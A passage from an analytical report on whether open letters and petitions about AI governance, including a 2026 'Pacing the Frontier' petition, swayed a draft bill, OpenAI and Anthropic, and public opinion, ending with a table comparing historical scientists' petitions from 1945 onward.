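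The petition therefore probably influenced the content of one draft bill. The evidence is moderate because the bill's wording matches the petition's and the idea was new to federal legislation. There is little reason to think the petition caused Congress to act. The draft is a long way from becoming law, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment.

### Did the companies change?

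OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, so it might have affected their behaviour. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". They proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text.

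Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in a post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

This is the kind of technical work that the petition's signers had said was missing, and Kaplan used their phrase in the title. But the petition can't have persuaded OpenAI of anything, because OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Altman told reporters in July, according to Axios. The petition and the November proposal are better understood as two steps by the same people than as cause and effect. Having signed publicly may still make it more embarrassing for them to retreat.

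Anthropic's chief executive had asked for tools to slow frontier AI development, but that didn't prevent the company from lobbying for something else. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, was harsher than Mowshowitz about the leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. On either reading, Anthropic was not offering Congress the strictest bill available. As of early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a slowdown because of a letter. OpenAI paused training in July in response to the Hugging Face breach.

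### Whether endorsements persuade the public

Letters might also work indirectly, by changing what voters think, but experiments suggest that this effect is small. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments in which people learned that scientists agree about climate change, vaccines or genetically modified food. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but shifted their own beliefs about the facts by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Those messages described a real consensus, which the rival letters on AI can't do.

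Scientists can lose trust when they take sides. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) studied about 4,000 Americans, telling some about the endorsement and showing the rest something unrelated. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less and scientists in general somewhat less, and they were far less likely to request the journal's articles about vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

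Endorsing a politician is an extreme form of advocacy. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist, who only reported a finding in some versions and urged action in others. Readers found the scientist about equally credible in every version except one that called for more nuclear power stations. This suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself.

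AI did not divide American voters neatly by party in 2026, so signers probably risked less than *Nature* did. That could change if one party adopts the cause. The experiments also measured how members of the public responded to a single message. But the politicians who quoted the extinction statement wanted an authority to cite, and a letter can give them one even if it doesn't change voters' minds.

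### AI letters beside earlier petitions

Officials granted, at least in part, several requests to hold back by vetoing SB 1047, delaying the AI Act or not restricting open models. Officials can meet such requests by doing less, while a treaty or a licensing system needs votes, money and staff. Those making the requests were mostly companies with lobbyists, so the letters were only the public part of their campaigns and may deserve little of the credit.

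Requests for new action did best when the signers could withhold something the other side needed. The biologists of 1974 controlled the experiments, while OpenAI's staff and, for a time, Google's engineers were hard to replace. The pacing petition's signers have similar power over their employers but have not used it. Opposition had a less consistent effect. The biologists succeeded with almost no opposition, but Google's employees won against their own management, and the "Right to Warn" signers got little from the companies even though hardly anyone argued publicly against them.

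The table's ratings of size and leverage are rough judgements. "Outcome" means what happened after the letter, whether or not it was the cause.

| Case | Size of the ask | Signers' leverage | Organised opposition | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Small in its final form | None | Officials and senior physicists | Bomb used | None |
| Test-ban appeal, 1957 | Large | Low | Teller and other weapons scientists | Partial ban in 1963 | Weak |
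| Berg letter, 1974 | Small | High | Little at first | Halt, then federal guidelines | Strong |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Small for signers, large in aim | Low, others could replace them | Pentagon, Marshall Institute | Programme continued | Weak |
| Cambridge Working Group, 2014 | Medium | Low | Scientists for Science | Three-year funding pause | Moderate |
| Great Barrington Declaration, 2020 | Large | Access to politicians | John Snow Memorandum | Mixed; England locked down again | Weak |
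| Autonomous weapons, 2015 and 2017 | Large | Low | Military powers | Treaty talks not begun by September 2026 | Weak |
| Google staff on Maven, 2018 | Medium | High, later lower | Management | Contract not renewed; pledge lasted until 2025 | Strong |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Large | Low | AI companies, AI ethics researchers | No pause | None on the pause, moderate on attention |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Very small | Some, through company heads | BCS, AI ethics researchers | Leaders quoted it | Strong on words, weak on policy |
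| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Large | Very high | The board | Altman reinstated | Strong |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Medium | Low | Little in public | Some protection in SB 53 | Weak |
| For SB 1047, 2024 | Large | Low | Companies, academics, members of Congress | Veto, then a narrower law | Weak |
| Against SB 1047, 2024 | Small, no new law | High | Researchers, company employees | Veto | Moderate |
| Delay to the EU AI Act, 2025 | Medium | High | Civil-society groups | Delay for high-risk systems only | Moderate at most |
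| Open weights, 2026 | Small, no new limits | High | Anthropic, in part | Reported exemption from review | Weak |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Medium | High but unused | White House, on international rules | Pacing powers in one draft bill | Moderate on the draft, none on the main request |
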